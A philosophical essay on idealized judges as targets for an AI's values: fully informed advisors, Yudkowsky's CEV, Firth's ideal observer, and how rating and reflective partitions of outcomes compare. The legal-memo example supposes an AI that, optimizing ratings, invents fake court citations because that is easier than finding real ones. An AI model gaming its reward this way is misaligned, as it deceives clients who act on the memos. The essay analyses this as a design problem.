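Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the idea of a fully informed advisor is incoherent. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains the argument by contrasting ice cream flavours with ways of life. Someone can compare liquorice with peach because eating either one doesn't change her tastes. A life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness are harder to compare, because each develops or suppresses the sensibilities a person needs to appreciate the other. A judge who could fully appreciate both would have to change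 so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer either.

David Sobel had raised a similar problem a year earlier. He assumed that some lives can be evaluated only from experience, and that living one life can spoil a person's ability to experience another without bias. In the best remedy he could find, the judge lives every life in turn, undergoes an amnesia procedure after each, and recovers all the memories at the end.

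Sobel objected to this remedy because remembering a life among thousands of others may be nothing like living it, so the judge at the end may be unable to evaluate it properly. He also objected that the process might drive her insane. Designers could require that she stay sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for her would go insane.

Shemmer thinks that the argument about incompatible points of view succeeds against Railton's account as it stands. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that imagining a fully informed advisor leads to difficulties, not that such an advisor is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about a person's options. If it means everything the person is capable of knowing, the advisor no longer has to appreciate lives that the person could not know about.

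Don Loeb, who largely agreed with Sobel, pointed out a problem with limiting the information. If the advisor knows only the science of her own day, then what is good for a person depends on when that person lives, which is implausible. An antibiotic that harms a patient would not count as worse for her, merely because nobody had yet discovered how it harms her. This limit would also defeat the purpose of the translation, since the facts in the AI's new world model may be exactly those that present science lacks. Norlin's limit is better, because a patient can learn about viruses and nuclei even if nobody around her has heard of them. But it still leaves out facts that no human could grasp, and a judge who could grasp them raises other problems.

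Loeb also objected that learning enough might take lifetimes, and that a person's judgments may keep changing as they learn more. The time needed matters less if an AI only has to predict the result, but continued change is a more serious problem because there may be no final judgment to predict.

Sobel's assumption that a judge must experience a life to evaluate it is also open to doubt. Someone who knows from experience what heroin addiction is like may rate the drug above everything else, but few people would want that judgment to count as a reason to give them heroin. Most comparisons also don't require surveying every possible life. The patient can tell that a visit without a rash is better than the same visit with one. The difficulty is greatest when outcomes differ in what kind of people live in them.

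### Too many voices

Even if each informed judge is possible, they may disagree with one another. Sobel pointed out that a person's outlook changes, so her idealized self at 30 may give different advice from her idealized self at 60. Choosing one age looks arbitrary, and a claim that all her informed selves would agree needs an argument.

In one reply, the AI simulates many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. Some of them form a parliament, where they vote on outcomes and trade support. The idea comes from Nick Bostrom's proposal for dealing with uncertainty between ethical theories that have no common scale. A member who cares a great deal about one decision can use most of its limited influence there. The parliament combines the members' judgments into a single result, and it needs no amnesia because no member has to live every life.

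But if Sobel is right that some lives can be judged only from the inside, no member of the parliament can compare its own life with all the others. The designers also have to choose the members. If most of the person's possible lives would drive her mad, most members chosen at random would be mad. Simulations detailed enough to vote might also have moral claims of their own.

The rules of bargaining matter too. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in one version of the parliament, in which a failure to agree makes a random member dictator. Suppose 99 of 100 members value a good future at 1 and no future at 0, and the last member wants a future that the others value at −100. If the talks fail, the 99 can expect

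0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

They would therefore be slightly better off with nothing, and the last member can demand the whole future in exchange for not making it hellish. In a parliament of one person's possible selves, a single malicious version could do the same. Designers can choose a different fallback, but they would need to examine its effects on the result just as carefully.

### When the order of learning changes the result

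Two versions of a person can start at the same time, learn the same things in a different order, and still disagree at the end. Suppose one version of the patient first sits with the stranger in hospital and then reads how little a single prescription adds to resistance. She is still thinking of the stranger, and calls w₄, the outcome with the resistant infection, bad with probability 0.9. Another version reads the figures first and decides that nobody was at fault. When she then sits with the stranger, she feels sorry but doesn't change her mind, and she calls w₄ good.

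Both versions call w₁ and w₂ good and w₃, the outcome with the rash, bad. With the hospital first, the cells are {w₁, w₂}, {w₃} and {w₄}. With the figures first, they are {w₁, w₂, w₄} and {w₃}. An AI could average over the orders, as it could average over presentations of an outcome to actual raters. If each order has probability 1/2, w₄ has a 0.45 probability of being judged bad and gets its own cell. Any positive weight on the hospital-first order would give w₄ its own cell, but the size of the weight determines how bad the AI takes w₄ to be. There is no standard order in which people learn everything, so someone has to choose the weights.

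The judges' own approval does not help choose an order. In Shemmer's example, an informed self has a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. Afterward he thinks his actual self should convert too. A version who did not convert would think the opposite, and each would approve of the path that led to his own view.

Yudkowsky expects some of this. He says that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs, and he leaves open whether different starting definitions of CEV would converge. His AI is supposed to detect the spread and, if it is too great, suspend itself or call a programmer instead of guessing. People can also hope that most reasonable orders give similar results, or accept a partial answer. Even if a person's informed selves disagree about w₄, nearly all of them may reject an outcome in which everyone dies. That would give the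 AI some firm prohibitions, though it would still need a way to rank the remaining outcomes.

### Why the informed self should decide

Rosati also doubted that an advisor's wishes would have any authority over the actual person. In Norlin's summary of her example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults and lacks the empathy to see how this hurts them. Her advisor has that empathy and wants her to be kinder. Rosati thought the woman might have no more reason to care about this than someone who hates chocolate has to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants it.

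Norlin says that whether people would care what their advisors want is an empirical question. According to Shemmer, Rosati was unsure how strong her own argument was. She accepted that the informed view can have authority if it addresses the concerns that led the person to seek a wider view. A patient who asks whether the antibiotic was a good idea already wants an answer that takes the facts into account.

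Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so can't guide her on what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of her motives. If the blunt friend already wants to be considerate, the advice to be kinder appeals to a motive she has. This reply doesn't help if she has no such ideal.

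Shemmer objects that the advisor needs some standard for giving advice, and that Railton doesn't supply one. An advisor might enjoy leisure and want his actual self to work hard. That could show that hard work is good for the actual self, or that the advisor is perverse. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would exclude the perverse one, but being benevolent means promoting someone's well-being, and well-being is what the account was supposed to explain.

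Shemmer instead requires the advisor to be able to justify his advice, at least in principle, to someone the actual self has good reason to trust. The convert could not do this if the facts left the conversion optional. The requirement resembles a limit on what Yudkowsky calls distance. But Shemmer concludes that even this version doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

Sobel's remaining objection is that an advisor used to a near-perfect life might think her actual self better off dead. She might judge like someone who finds an ordinary day after an accident unbearable only because she compares it with her life before. The AI could give the advisor accurate knowledge of how her actual self experiences life, and have her judge that life by its own ups and downs instead of comparing it with the advisor's. This fits with making preferences coherent, because judgments that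 depend on a starting point can produce circular preferences, which the AI has to remove anyway. But it adds a rule about how the advisor should judge. The parliament does not clearly avoid the problem either, since every member may have grown used to a better life.

### A definition of value or a guide to it

Most of these objections began in a debate about what a person's good is. If her good is whatever her advisor would want for her, the advisor has to be possible and right in every case. An advisor used only as a guide to her good just has to do better than the alternatives, such as star ratings. Arbital separates these uses. It describes a theory that defines "right" in terms of what an idealized version of the speaker would want, and treats CEV as a proposal for what to do with a very advanced AI. A person can reject the theory and still think CEV is worth using.

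The arguments about incompatible lives are much weaker as objections to using idealized judgments as a guide. An AI can consult judges who know a great deal about two outcomes even if nobody could know everything about all possible lives. Sobel's worry about insanity no longer applies, because a guide doesn't need the amnesia procedure. Loeb's complaint about limited information is also weaker, because every guide works with the information available. But a guide for translating values still has to use the facts in the new model.

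The problems of conflicting voices and of the order of learning remain, because the AI still needs a ranking. Sobel's "better off dead" objection becomes more serious, because an AI might act on a verdict that serves in philosophy as a counterexample to a definition. The dispute about authority becomes a question of how much evidence the informed self's judgment gives about what matters to the actual person. That evidence is good when the actual person would accept the informed self's reasons as soon as she heard them, and it weakens as the two selves grow further apart.

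The lower standard for a guide also assumes that someone can correct it. Once an AI has merged outcomes and started to maximize the resulting utility function, it has no other standard for judging the guide wrong, so the guide works like a definition. Yudkowsky tries to prevent this by making CEV a starting point, whose purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". If people would predictably object to the rules later, the AI changes them now. But it predicts those objections with the same extrapolation, so if the extrapolation wrongly predicts that people will be pleased, the AI gets no warning. Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult a target for anyone's first advanced AI.

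Actual consent could provide an outside check on predictions of idealized judgment. Yudkowsky thinks that between humans, a friend who still disagrees after hearing the argument should have the last word, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's judgments and too fond of interfering. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between users who authorize an AI to align their actions with their higher goals and users who have such goals imposed on them. A patient could allow an AI to act on what she would think once she knew about viruses, and refuse any further extrapolation. But her consent is itself an actual judgment, with the usual faults, and she can't consent for the stranger in hospital.

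### Judging from a fixed later time

*Constructive Alignment* contains a formal version of reflective judgment that needs no hypothetical self. It consults the person's own preferences at a fixed later time T. Its model runs in steps from 0 to T, and at each step t the person has preferences θ_t and beliefs b_t, both of which the AI may influence. A trajectory τ is the complete sequence of events, preferences and beliefs. D(τ; θ_T) is her dissatisfaction with that trajectory from the standpoint of her preferences at T, and it is high if she would then prefer some readily available change to what happened. The AI may follow a policy only if

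D(τ; θ_T) < ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the designers set. Within this limit and several others, the AI maximizes its estimate of her well-being.

Fixing T leaves one judge instead of Sobel's many. She is a real person we can ask, and she has lived through the events, so we don't have to imagine her living other lives or losing her memory between them.

The choice of T is still arbitrary, and *Constructive Alignment* presents the fixed time as a simplification. Five days after the video call, the patient has no rash yet and may see nothing to regret. Decades later she may have dementia, or she may have died, leaving no one to make the judgment. The paper mentions that designers could instead require approval throughout a period, or count regret at several times with less weight on later ones. Both options reintroduce judgments from more than one time and require a rule for combining them.

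Waiting also does not make her fully informed. A separate condition forbids the AI from increasing the expected error in the factual beliefs that shape her preferences, but does not require the AI to correct existing errors. If she never hears of the stranger, she may judge w₄ and w₂ alike at time T, as she did a month after the call.

A later T also gives the AI more time to change the judge. *Constructive Alignment* therefore compares her expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

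Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where d is a measure of distance. The sum of Δ(t) over all steps must stay within a budget B, and each Δ(t) must stay below a fixed maximum. Suppose the AI shifts her preferences by 0.05 and the shift lasts. It uses up 0.5 of the budget over ten steps and 5 over a hundred. With the same B, a later T therefore rules out more lasting changes, including changes that she made for good reasons. The result also depends on the baseline. The paper suggests minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, and concedes that comparison with no intervention is a poor standard when addiction or discrimination has shaped what someone wants.

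Even with limits on influence, the judgment still depends on the path. Each trajectory has its own θ_T, so the judge changes with the events she judges. At T, the patient may approve of her life whether or not she has converted to a religion. If she would approve in both cases, both trajectories meet the condition, and an AI that used only this approval as its prediction target would put them in the same cell.

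## The case for an ideal observer defined by its traits

An ideal observer whose traits are listed in advance does not change with the events she judges. The best-known list comes from Roderick Firth's 1952 paper *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*.

Firth was analysing ethical language. He held that calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. He called the theory absolutist because this meaning does not vary with the speaker, as it would if "wrong" meant "what my own informed self would condemn". Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, gives the six traits on Firth's list:

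- The observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts. She doesn't start with knowledge of right and wrong, because that would make the definition circular.
- She is omnipercipient, which means that she can imagine all these facts vividly. Firth mentions the suggestion that people treat strangers worse than brothers largely because they can't picture strangers' joys and sorrows as well.
- She is disinterested, so she has no stake in what happens to any particular person.
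- She is dispassionate, so jealousy or a personal hatred can't sway her.
- She is consistent, and reacts to the same case in the same way each time.
- In all other respects she is a normal human being.

Firth deliberately left love and compassion off his list of the ideal observer's traits. He thought that whatever they add to a person's judgment comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, and the list already includes both.

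Firth required the observer to be omniscient because he saw no way to pick out the relevant facts in advance, though omniscience may seem excessive for judging a video call with a doctor. A fact is relevant if it would change the observer's reaction, so we need the observer before we can select the facts. Richard Brandt proposed starting with an observer whose beliefs are still unspecified, and counting a fact as relevant if knowing it would change her reaction. Firth replied that gaps in her knowledge can make an important fact look irrelevant. If she doesn't know that a man is engaged, she won't react to the news that he has married someone else. Campbell repairs the test by running it on the facts in every possible order, and counts a fact as relevant if removing it changes the reaction even once. This works as a definition, though nobody could carry it out. The grouping rule avoids the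 problem because the judge receives the whole outcome w, and facts that never affect her verdict drop out when the AI merges outcomes into cells.

### Starting from a list instead of a person

Suppose an AI builds two judges for the antibiotic example, one an informed version of the patient and the other an observer with the traits on Firth's list. Both know all the facts, but only the patient's informed self may still care mostly about her own health. The AI has to fill in the rest of the informed self's character from the patient's own temperament and ideals, and the rest of the observer's from normal human psychology. For a second patient, the AI needs a second informed self, who may divide the outcomes differently, but it can keep the same observer.

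The main advantage of the ideal observer as a prediction target is that it could remove the need to combine different people's judgments. The AI's utility function has to cover everyone it affects, and reflective judgments may provide as many partitions as there are people. If all ideal observers agree, there is only one partition. The observer is also free of self-interest, so it counts the stranger from the start, whereas a thousand patients who each cared only about their own visits would outvote her.

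A shared judge also gives people something to disagree about. Two patients who give opposite answers about w₄, the outcome with the resistant infection, can both be right if each is predicting what their own informed self would say, but at least one is wrong if they are predicting the same observer. Theories that tie ethical truth to somebody's mental state have difficulty explaining genuine disagreement, and *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory can explain it.

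People who would have judged differently may still have a reason to accept the observer's verdict. In *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, Taliaferro (2005) describes someone who condemns an act while believing that she would approve of it if she were impartial, knew the facts and felt how it affected everyone involved. That would be a peculiar position, though less so for someone who doubts that morality is impartial, such as a mother who thinks she owes her own child more than a stranger's. But an impartial judge could still approve of people who favour those they love, as Kawall (2006) points out in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*.

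Because the list of traits is open, critics can also dispute them one at a time. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the observer should be passionate, since passion provides motivation and keeps ethical decisions within human reach. Campbell removes omnipercipience. A man who loathes beetroot chips can still buy them for a friend because he cares about the friend and knows she enjoys them, without having to imagine enjoying them himself. If Campbell is right, the observer only needs to know how well each life goes for the person who lives it, which also avoids much of Rosati's objection that nobody could fully appreciate every way of life. In principle, an AI could work out the partition with and without a disputed trait to show people which outcomes the dispute affects.

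### What "otherwise normal" has to contain

The listed traits yield a single partition only if all observers who have them react alike. In an exchange with Firth published in 1955, Brandt saw a good deal of merit in Firth's theory, granting among other things that it explains why people value the advice of knowledgeable and impartial friends. But he defended a relativistic version of it, which gives up Firth's claim that ethical statements mean the same thing no matter who makes them.

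Firth's other five traits give the observer knowledge and remove bias, but they don't determine what she favours. Richard Henson objected in 1956 that he saw no reason why such an observer would approve of people being happy rather than unhappy. The reason has to come from Firth's requirement that she be otherwise normal, so whether observers agree depends on what counts as normal.

Most people like others to be happy, but some enjoy other people's misery, and psychopaths may not care either way. Campbell points out that if anyone with the other traits qualifies, some ideal observers will be sadists. Defining "normal" by what most people are like excludes sadists only while they are a minority, and they would become the norm if an accident killed everyone else. A designer can tie the word to people as they are now, but values would still depend on what people happen to be like, which the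 philosopher David Lewis found disturbing. People might have been disposed to value seasickness and "petty sleaze", and they would then have called those things values as confidently as they use the word today.

Excluding sadists still leaves people with different upbringings and temperaments. One person may have learned that a promise binds even when keeping it would hurt someone, and another that it doesn't. Neither has to be ignorant, biased or inconsistent. For their idealized versions to agree, "normal" must include a common way of weighing promises against harms, and one person's gain against another's loss. Either people already share these weights despite their differences, which is an empirical claim, or the designer has to supply them.

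The participants in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues often disagreed, but none of them was omniscient, so the study does not settle whether ideal observers would disagree. Philosophers are also divided on the question. According to Taliaferro, Thomas Carson's 1984 version of the theory allows ideal observers to disagree. Taliaferro argued in 1988 that there is no reason to suppose they would.

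### Dividing a scarce medicine

One reason to expect disagreement is that equally impartial people can weigh gains and losses differently. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same illness, and each will die in a year without treatment. There is only one supply of the medicine. Assume each extra year of life is equally good for the person who lives it.

Two ideal observers judge the possible outcomes. The summing observer adds up the years that Ana and Ben live. The priority observer gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, so she adds up the square roots of the years. For her, giving someone 4 years instead of 1 is worth as much as giving someone 49 years instead of 36.

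| Outcome | Ana's years | Ben's years | Summing observer's score | Priority observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁: Ben gets all the medicine | 1 | 49 | 50 | 8 |
| m₂: they share it, and both respond well | 25 | 25 | 50 | 10 |
| m₃: they share it, and Ana responds less well | 16 | 25 | 41 | 9 |
| m₄: they share it, but part of it has spoiled | 16 | 16 | 32 | 8 |

If Y is the summing observer's score, the cells are {m₁, m₂}, {m₃} and {m₄}. If Y is the priority observer's score, they are {m₁, m₄}, {m₂} and {m₃}. Neither partition is finer than the other. An AI that uses the summing observer's partition treats m₁ and m₂ as the same, although Ana lives 1 year in one and 25 in the other. If it uses the priority observer's partition, it treats m₁ and m₄ as the same, although the two patients together live 18 fewer years in m₄ than in m₁. The observers also rank m₁ and m₃ in opposite ways.

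Both observers can have every trait on Firth's list. They know the same facts and can picture both lives. If Ana and Ben swapped years, neither score would change, so neither observer favours a particular person. Each applies one formula consistently, and some normal people lean toward each formula.

Each observer could argue that the other lacks a required trait. The summing observer might say that the priority observer pities Ana and so isn't dispassionate, but the priority observer would give Ben the same weight it gives Ana if he were the one worse off. The priority observer might say that anyone who had vividly pictured Ana's death would not let Ben's extra years outweigh it, but the summing observer can picture her death in full and still think that 24 more years for Ben matter more than 15 for her. Either objection would succeed only if a designer interpreted the trait in a way that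 already assumed the answer.

Adding a trait that looks neutral doesn't resolve the dispute either. The economist John Harsanyi's impartial observer, which Campbell discusses, forms preferences as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. With an even chance of being Ana or Ben, she can expect 25 years on average in m₁ and 20.5 in m₃. Harsanyi used his observer to argue for adding up people's welfare, and a judge who cares only about the average will choose m₁. A more cautious judge may choose m₃ to avoid the risk of living only one year. The designer has to specify the judge's attitude to risk, which decides the case just as the choice between the two formulas did.

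### Benevolent and virtuous observers

Firth's list of traits doesn't settle whether the observer would prefer m₁ or m₃. A richer list can settle it, but then the designer may simply have written the verdict into the traits. If "gives priority to the worst off" is one of them, the preference for m₃ follows from that trait without any need to consult an observer.

Campbell openly includes a rich trait, benevolence, in his definition of the ideal observer. The observer is rational, knows the relevant facts and cares impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake, which is what Campbell means by benevolence. He drops the "otherwise normal" clause and gives the observer only as much psychology as these traits require. Including benevolence answers Henson, because a benevolent observer approves of happiness by definition. Campbell also presents his theory as a proposal for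 revising the concept of moral value, so he doesn't have to claim that the ordinary concept already contains benevolence.

He suspects that there is only one such observer, though he recommends suspending judgment, and asks what could make the reactions of two of them differ. Ana and Ben's case suggests that they could differ over how welfare is distributed. Impartiality, as Campbell defines it, forbids giving Ana's welfare extra weight because she is Ana, but not because she has less. His rational observer knows that gains of 100 units for each of two people add up to 200, but she could know this and still care how the people share the total. Benevolence rules out the sadists but not the priority observer.

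*Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (Kawall 2004) gives the observer a wider range of virtues. An action is right if a fully informed, unimpaired and virtuous observer would deem it right. Critics object that she may only be detecting moral facts that hold independently of her, in which case the theory should start from those facts. Kawall answers that her character is enough to explain her verdicts. She approves of telling the truth because she is honest and of well-being because she is benevolent, and when the two conflict she relies on her own weighting of them. On this view, there need not be a correct way to divide the medicine before she considers it.

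Kawall acknowledges that the theory needs an independent account of the virtues. To give the AI a single partition, it would also need an account of how to weigh these concerns, since two honest and benevolent people can weigh them differently. He says little about such cases in ethics, but he allows for them in a comparison with humour. If a great comedian who is sober and understands all the references finds a joke funny, it can count as funny even if another great comedian doesn't laugh.

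If ethics works like this, a choice is right when at least one virtuous observer would deem it right. Firth's definition requires the same reaction from every ideal observer. Suppose that all four outcomes are available, and that an observer deems a choice right when no outcome is better by her own score. The summing observer then accepts m₁ and m₂, and the priority observer accepts only m₂. With the same observers and scores, the cells are {m₁, m₂} and {m₃, m₄} if one approval is enough, but {m₂} and {m₁, m₃, m₄} if approval must be unanimous.

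If a doctor asks whether she may choose m₁ or m₃ when these are the only options, it is reasonable to answer that she may choose either. That answer is less reasonable for an AI that maximizes a utility function, because if both choices have the same utility, a trivial difference in cost could determine whether Ana lives one year or sixteen.

The AI could instead keep both observers' scores as a pair. The pairs (50, 8), (50, 10), (41, 9) and (32, 8) are all different, so every outcome gets its own cell, and the abstraction keeps each difference that matters to either observer. The observers conflict only over m₁ and m₃, since neither thinks any outcome is better than m₂ or worse than m₄.

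*A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, by Ben-Moshe, quotes Carson as saying that if ideal observers agree on only some moral issues, the theory supports a view between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism. Ben-Moshe thinks that Firth idealized too much, and he follows Adam Smith in building a more modest judge from the psychology of actual people. On this account, people first learn to see themselves through others' eyes, and then imagine a spectator who is better informed and less biased than the people around them. This spectator may still share the prejudices of their society, so that a slaveholder counts only other slaveholders among "all concerned". A second, universal spectator counts everyone the action affects.

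Ben-Moshe's universal spectator rules out slavery and genocide but lets societies keep different customs, such as standards of politeness. An AI could likewise treat the verdicts that all observers share as firm limits and leave the rest to local judgment. That works well for manners, because different societies can follow different rules at the same time. But Ana and Ben depend on the same supply of medicine, so if m₁ and m₃ are the only options, someone still has to decide how much Ben's longer life counts against Ana's.

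## Which target draws the finer distinctions

Idealizing a judge by giving her full information can add distinctions, because she can tell more outcomes apart, but it can also remove some. In the antibiotic example, the patient's reflective judgments separate the visit that led to the rash from the others, but they group together the visit without a prescription and the visit with a harmless one, which she had given different star ratings. Each partition makes a distinction that the other lacks, so neither is finer than the other.

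### How idealizing splits and merges outcomes

With more information, people can distinguish outcomes that looked the same before. A shopper may be happy with a chatbot's recommendation during the conversation and find out later that the item lacks the features she wanted. According to *RLHS* (2025), existing methods train such chatbots on her immediate satisfaction. That puts good and bad purchases in the same cell if the conversations went equally well. The paper proposes showing evaluators a real or simulated result of the purchase before they give feedback, so they can tell the two apart.

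Information about where something came from can also split a cell. In *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, one group of viewers believed that people had made a set of artworks and gave it an average score of 5.12, while another group believed that AI had made it and gave it 4.47. The design of *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) can show whether a particular person's judgment changes, because readers answered the same questions about a text's author before and after learning what share of the text AI had generated or edited.

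Removing a bias has the opposite effect, because it merges outcomes that people rated differently for irrelevant reasons. A preference for long answers may be such a bias. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 chatbot answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Before rating, participants were asked how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and safety, but not about length. Of the 12 features the researchers measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. Among answers to the same question, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher on average.

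Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, changed document length directly. Practising lawyers compared legal documents that a language model had written to different standards, and preferred the better one in 70.3% of 300 comparisons. The researchers then had the model rewrite each weaker document to be longer than the better one. When the same lawyers compared the pairs again, they preferred the better document only 43.7% of the time.

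Neither result proves that the preference is a bias because, as Yang and colleagues point out, longer documents may be better. In written comments, more chatbot users asked for longer answers than for shorter ones. A reflective judge would have reason to merge two documents if one were just a padded version of the other, but not if the extra pages covered an argument the other had missed.

The artworks raise the same problem. A viewer who learns that a machine painted a picture may decide that she values sincerity and keep the distinction between human and machine paintings, or decide that she was prejudiced and drop it. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses a similar case from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying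 at home. These preferences are circular, but Maurice can remove the circularity by splitting "staying at home" into two outcomes, because staying at home makes him look like a coward if he turned down a mountaineering trip but not if he turned down Rome.

Broome worried that people could make any preferences consistent by splitting outcomes like this. He suggested counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one. Another remedy he considered is to keep all the outcomes separate but require people to be indifferent between two that don't differ in such a way. For an AI that groups outcomes by rational preferences, both remedies produce the same groups. But somebody still has to decide whether looking like a coward is a good enough reason for a preference, and more facts about Maurice's weekend may not help. Mamou argues that standard decision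 theory cannot settle this, because it assumes that the description of the outcomes already contains everything relevant to the agent.

### A condition for the reflective partition to be finer

We can state exactly when idealizing only adds distinctions. Let R be the actual rating and V the reflective judgment. For each outcome w, write r(w) for the rating distribution P(R|w) and v(w) for the distribution of reflective judgments P(V|w). If the informed judge always gives the same verdict on an outcome, v(w) amounts to that verdict. The reflective partition is at least as fine as the rating partition exactly when there is a function f such that

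r(w) = f(v(w)) for every outcome w.

Suppose first that such a function f exists. Two outcomes in the same reflective cell have the same v, so f gives them the same r and they lie in the same rating cell. Every reflective cell therefore lies inside a rating cell, which is what "at least as fine" means.

Now suppose that every reflective cell lies inside a rating cell. To construct f, for each value x of v, pick an outcome w with v(w) = x and let f(x) = r(w). The choice of w makes no difference, because all outcomes with v(w) = x are in the same reflective cell and so have the same r.

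The reflective judgment must be a sufficient statistic for the rating, so that an AI could calculate the rating cells from it.

The condition holds for a rater who reaches her reflective judgment and then presses the wrong button one time in ten, because her ratings depend only on that judgment and random error. It fails if even one pair of outcomes gets the same reflective judgment but different rating distributions. The French chatbot arena probably contains such pairs, since the same texts won far fewer votes when they appeared all at once, and few people would care about this difference on reflection.

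Exchanging R and V in the same proof shows that the rating partition is at least as fine as the reflective one exactly when v(w) is a function of r(w). This condition fails if raters miss a single fact that would change their reflective judgment. Since most people are somewhat biased and somewhat ignorant, we should expect neither partition to be at least as fine as the other.

### Eight legal memos

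An invented example shows how much information each partition can lose. A client receives a lawyer's memo, which may be convincing or not (visible quality, q = 1 or 0) and well formatted or not (visible polish, s = 1 or 0). The court cases it cites may be real or made up (hidden genuineness, g = 1 or 0). The eight combinations are equally likely. The client rates the memo when it arrives and cannot tell whether the cases are real.

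On reflection, the client doesn't care about the formatting. An unconvincing memo is worth 0 because the client ignores it. The client acts on a convincing memo, so it is worth +1 if its cases are real and −1 if they are not.

| q | s | Probability of approval | Reflective value if the cases are real | Reflective value if they are made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
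| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | +1 | −1 |

The rating partition has four equally likely cells, one for each row, so identifying a memo's cell takes 2 bits. The reflective partition has one cell with probability 1/2 and two with probability 1/4, so identifying a memo's cell takes 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits on average. Neither partition refines the other, because only the rating partition separates well-formatted memos from badly formatted ones, and only the reflective partition separates convincing memos with real cases from convincing memos with invented cases.

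Although the rating partition carries more bits, it loses all the reflective value. Suppose an AI keeps only the rating cells and gives each one the average reflective value of the memos in it. Both cells of unconvincing memos get 0. Each cell of convincing memos contains one worth +1 and one worth −1, so it also gets 0. The AI is therefore indifferent among all eight memos.

The loss in the other direction is much smaller. If the AI keeps only the reflective cells, the average approval is 0.2 for unconvincing memos and 0.7 for convincing ones, whether their cases are real or not. These averages preserve about 86% of the variance in approval. An AI that chose a convincing memo with real cases could therefore expect a 0.7 probability of approval, compared with a maximum of 0.8.

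The loss of reflective value is total only because half of the convincing memos have invented cases. If 90% had real cases, the average value of a convincing memo would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and the AI would at least prefer convincing memos to unconvincing ones. But that average describes the memos people wrote before the AI started to choose. If inventing cases is easier than finding them, the AI will invent them, and its utility function will still assign 0.8 to every convincing memo.

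### Keeping both sets of distinctions or only the shared ones

Partitions can be combined in two standard ways. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, illustrate them with two systems that label the vehicles at an intersection. System A labels a vehicle "car", while system B distinguishes sedans from SUVs. The common refinement, or join, records both labels. The common coarsening, or meet, records only what can be determined from either label alone, in this case that the vehicle is a light one.

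The common refinement of the memo partitions separates two memos if their ratings or reflective judgments differ. It has two cells with probability 1/4, for unconvincing memos with good and bad formatting, and four cells with probability 1/8, one for each convincing memo. Identifying a memo's cell takes 2.5 bits on average, close to the 3 bits of a full description. The partition omits only whether the cases in an unconvincing memo are real. An AI that keeps this partition can pick the convincing, well-formatted memo with real cases, which is best by both standards.

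Two memos share a cell in the common coarsening if a chain of links connects them, where a link joins any two memos that at least one of the partitions merges. Reflection links all the unconvincing memos. Among the four convincing memos, ratings link those with real cases to those with invented ones, and reflection links those with good formatting to those with bad, so a chain connects all four. No link connects a convincing memo to an unconvincing one, so the common coarsening has two cells and carries 1 bit.

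An AI with this partition can predict whether a memo will influence the client, but not whether the influence will be good. The average reflective value is 0 in both cells, so the AI is as indifferent as it was with the rating partition, even though this partition keeps 1 of the 1.5 bits of information in the reflective judgment.

A single coincidence can also make the common coarsening trivial. Suppose raters care equally about substance and formatting, and give an unconvincing, well-formatted memo and a convincing, badly formatted one the same approval probability of 0.45. This tie merges the two cells of the common coarsening, so it no longer draws any distinctions. The approval probability still carries half a bit of information about the reflective judgment, on average. Karakasis and Saad report a general result that Peter Gács and János Körner published in 1973. The information in a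 common coarsening never exceeds the information that two variables carry about each other, and it is zero for most distributions of practical interest.

### Questions, people and tolerances

How fine a partition is depends partly on idealization, but designers can also get finer distinctions from ordinary raters by asking more questions. If clients said separately whether a memo was convincing and whether it was well formatted, and later whether its cases turned out to be real, their answers could separate all eight memos without idealization. An extra question can split cells of the partition but never merge them, and it splits none if its answer already follows from the other answers.

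Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result about models of an environment. They treat two models as equivalent if both give the same value calculations for a chosen set of policies and functions. As the set grows, fewer models are equivalent to the true one, until only a perfect model remains. Adding a linear combination of functions already in the set rules out no further models.

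The AI may also need finer distinctions to predict further ahead. *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States* notes that two histories can give the same predictions for the next few observations but different ones for the more distant future. A partition used to predict only the next few observations can merge those histories. Similarly, the rash got its own cell only once the AI had to predict the patient's rating a month after the call.

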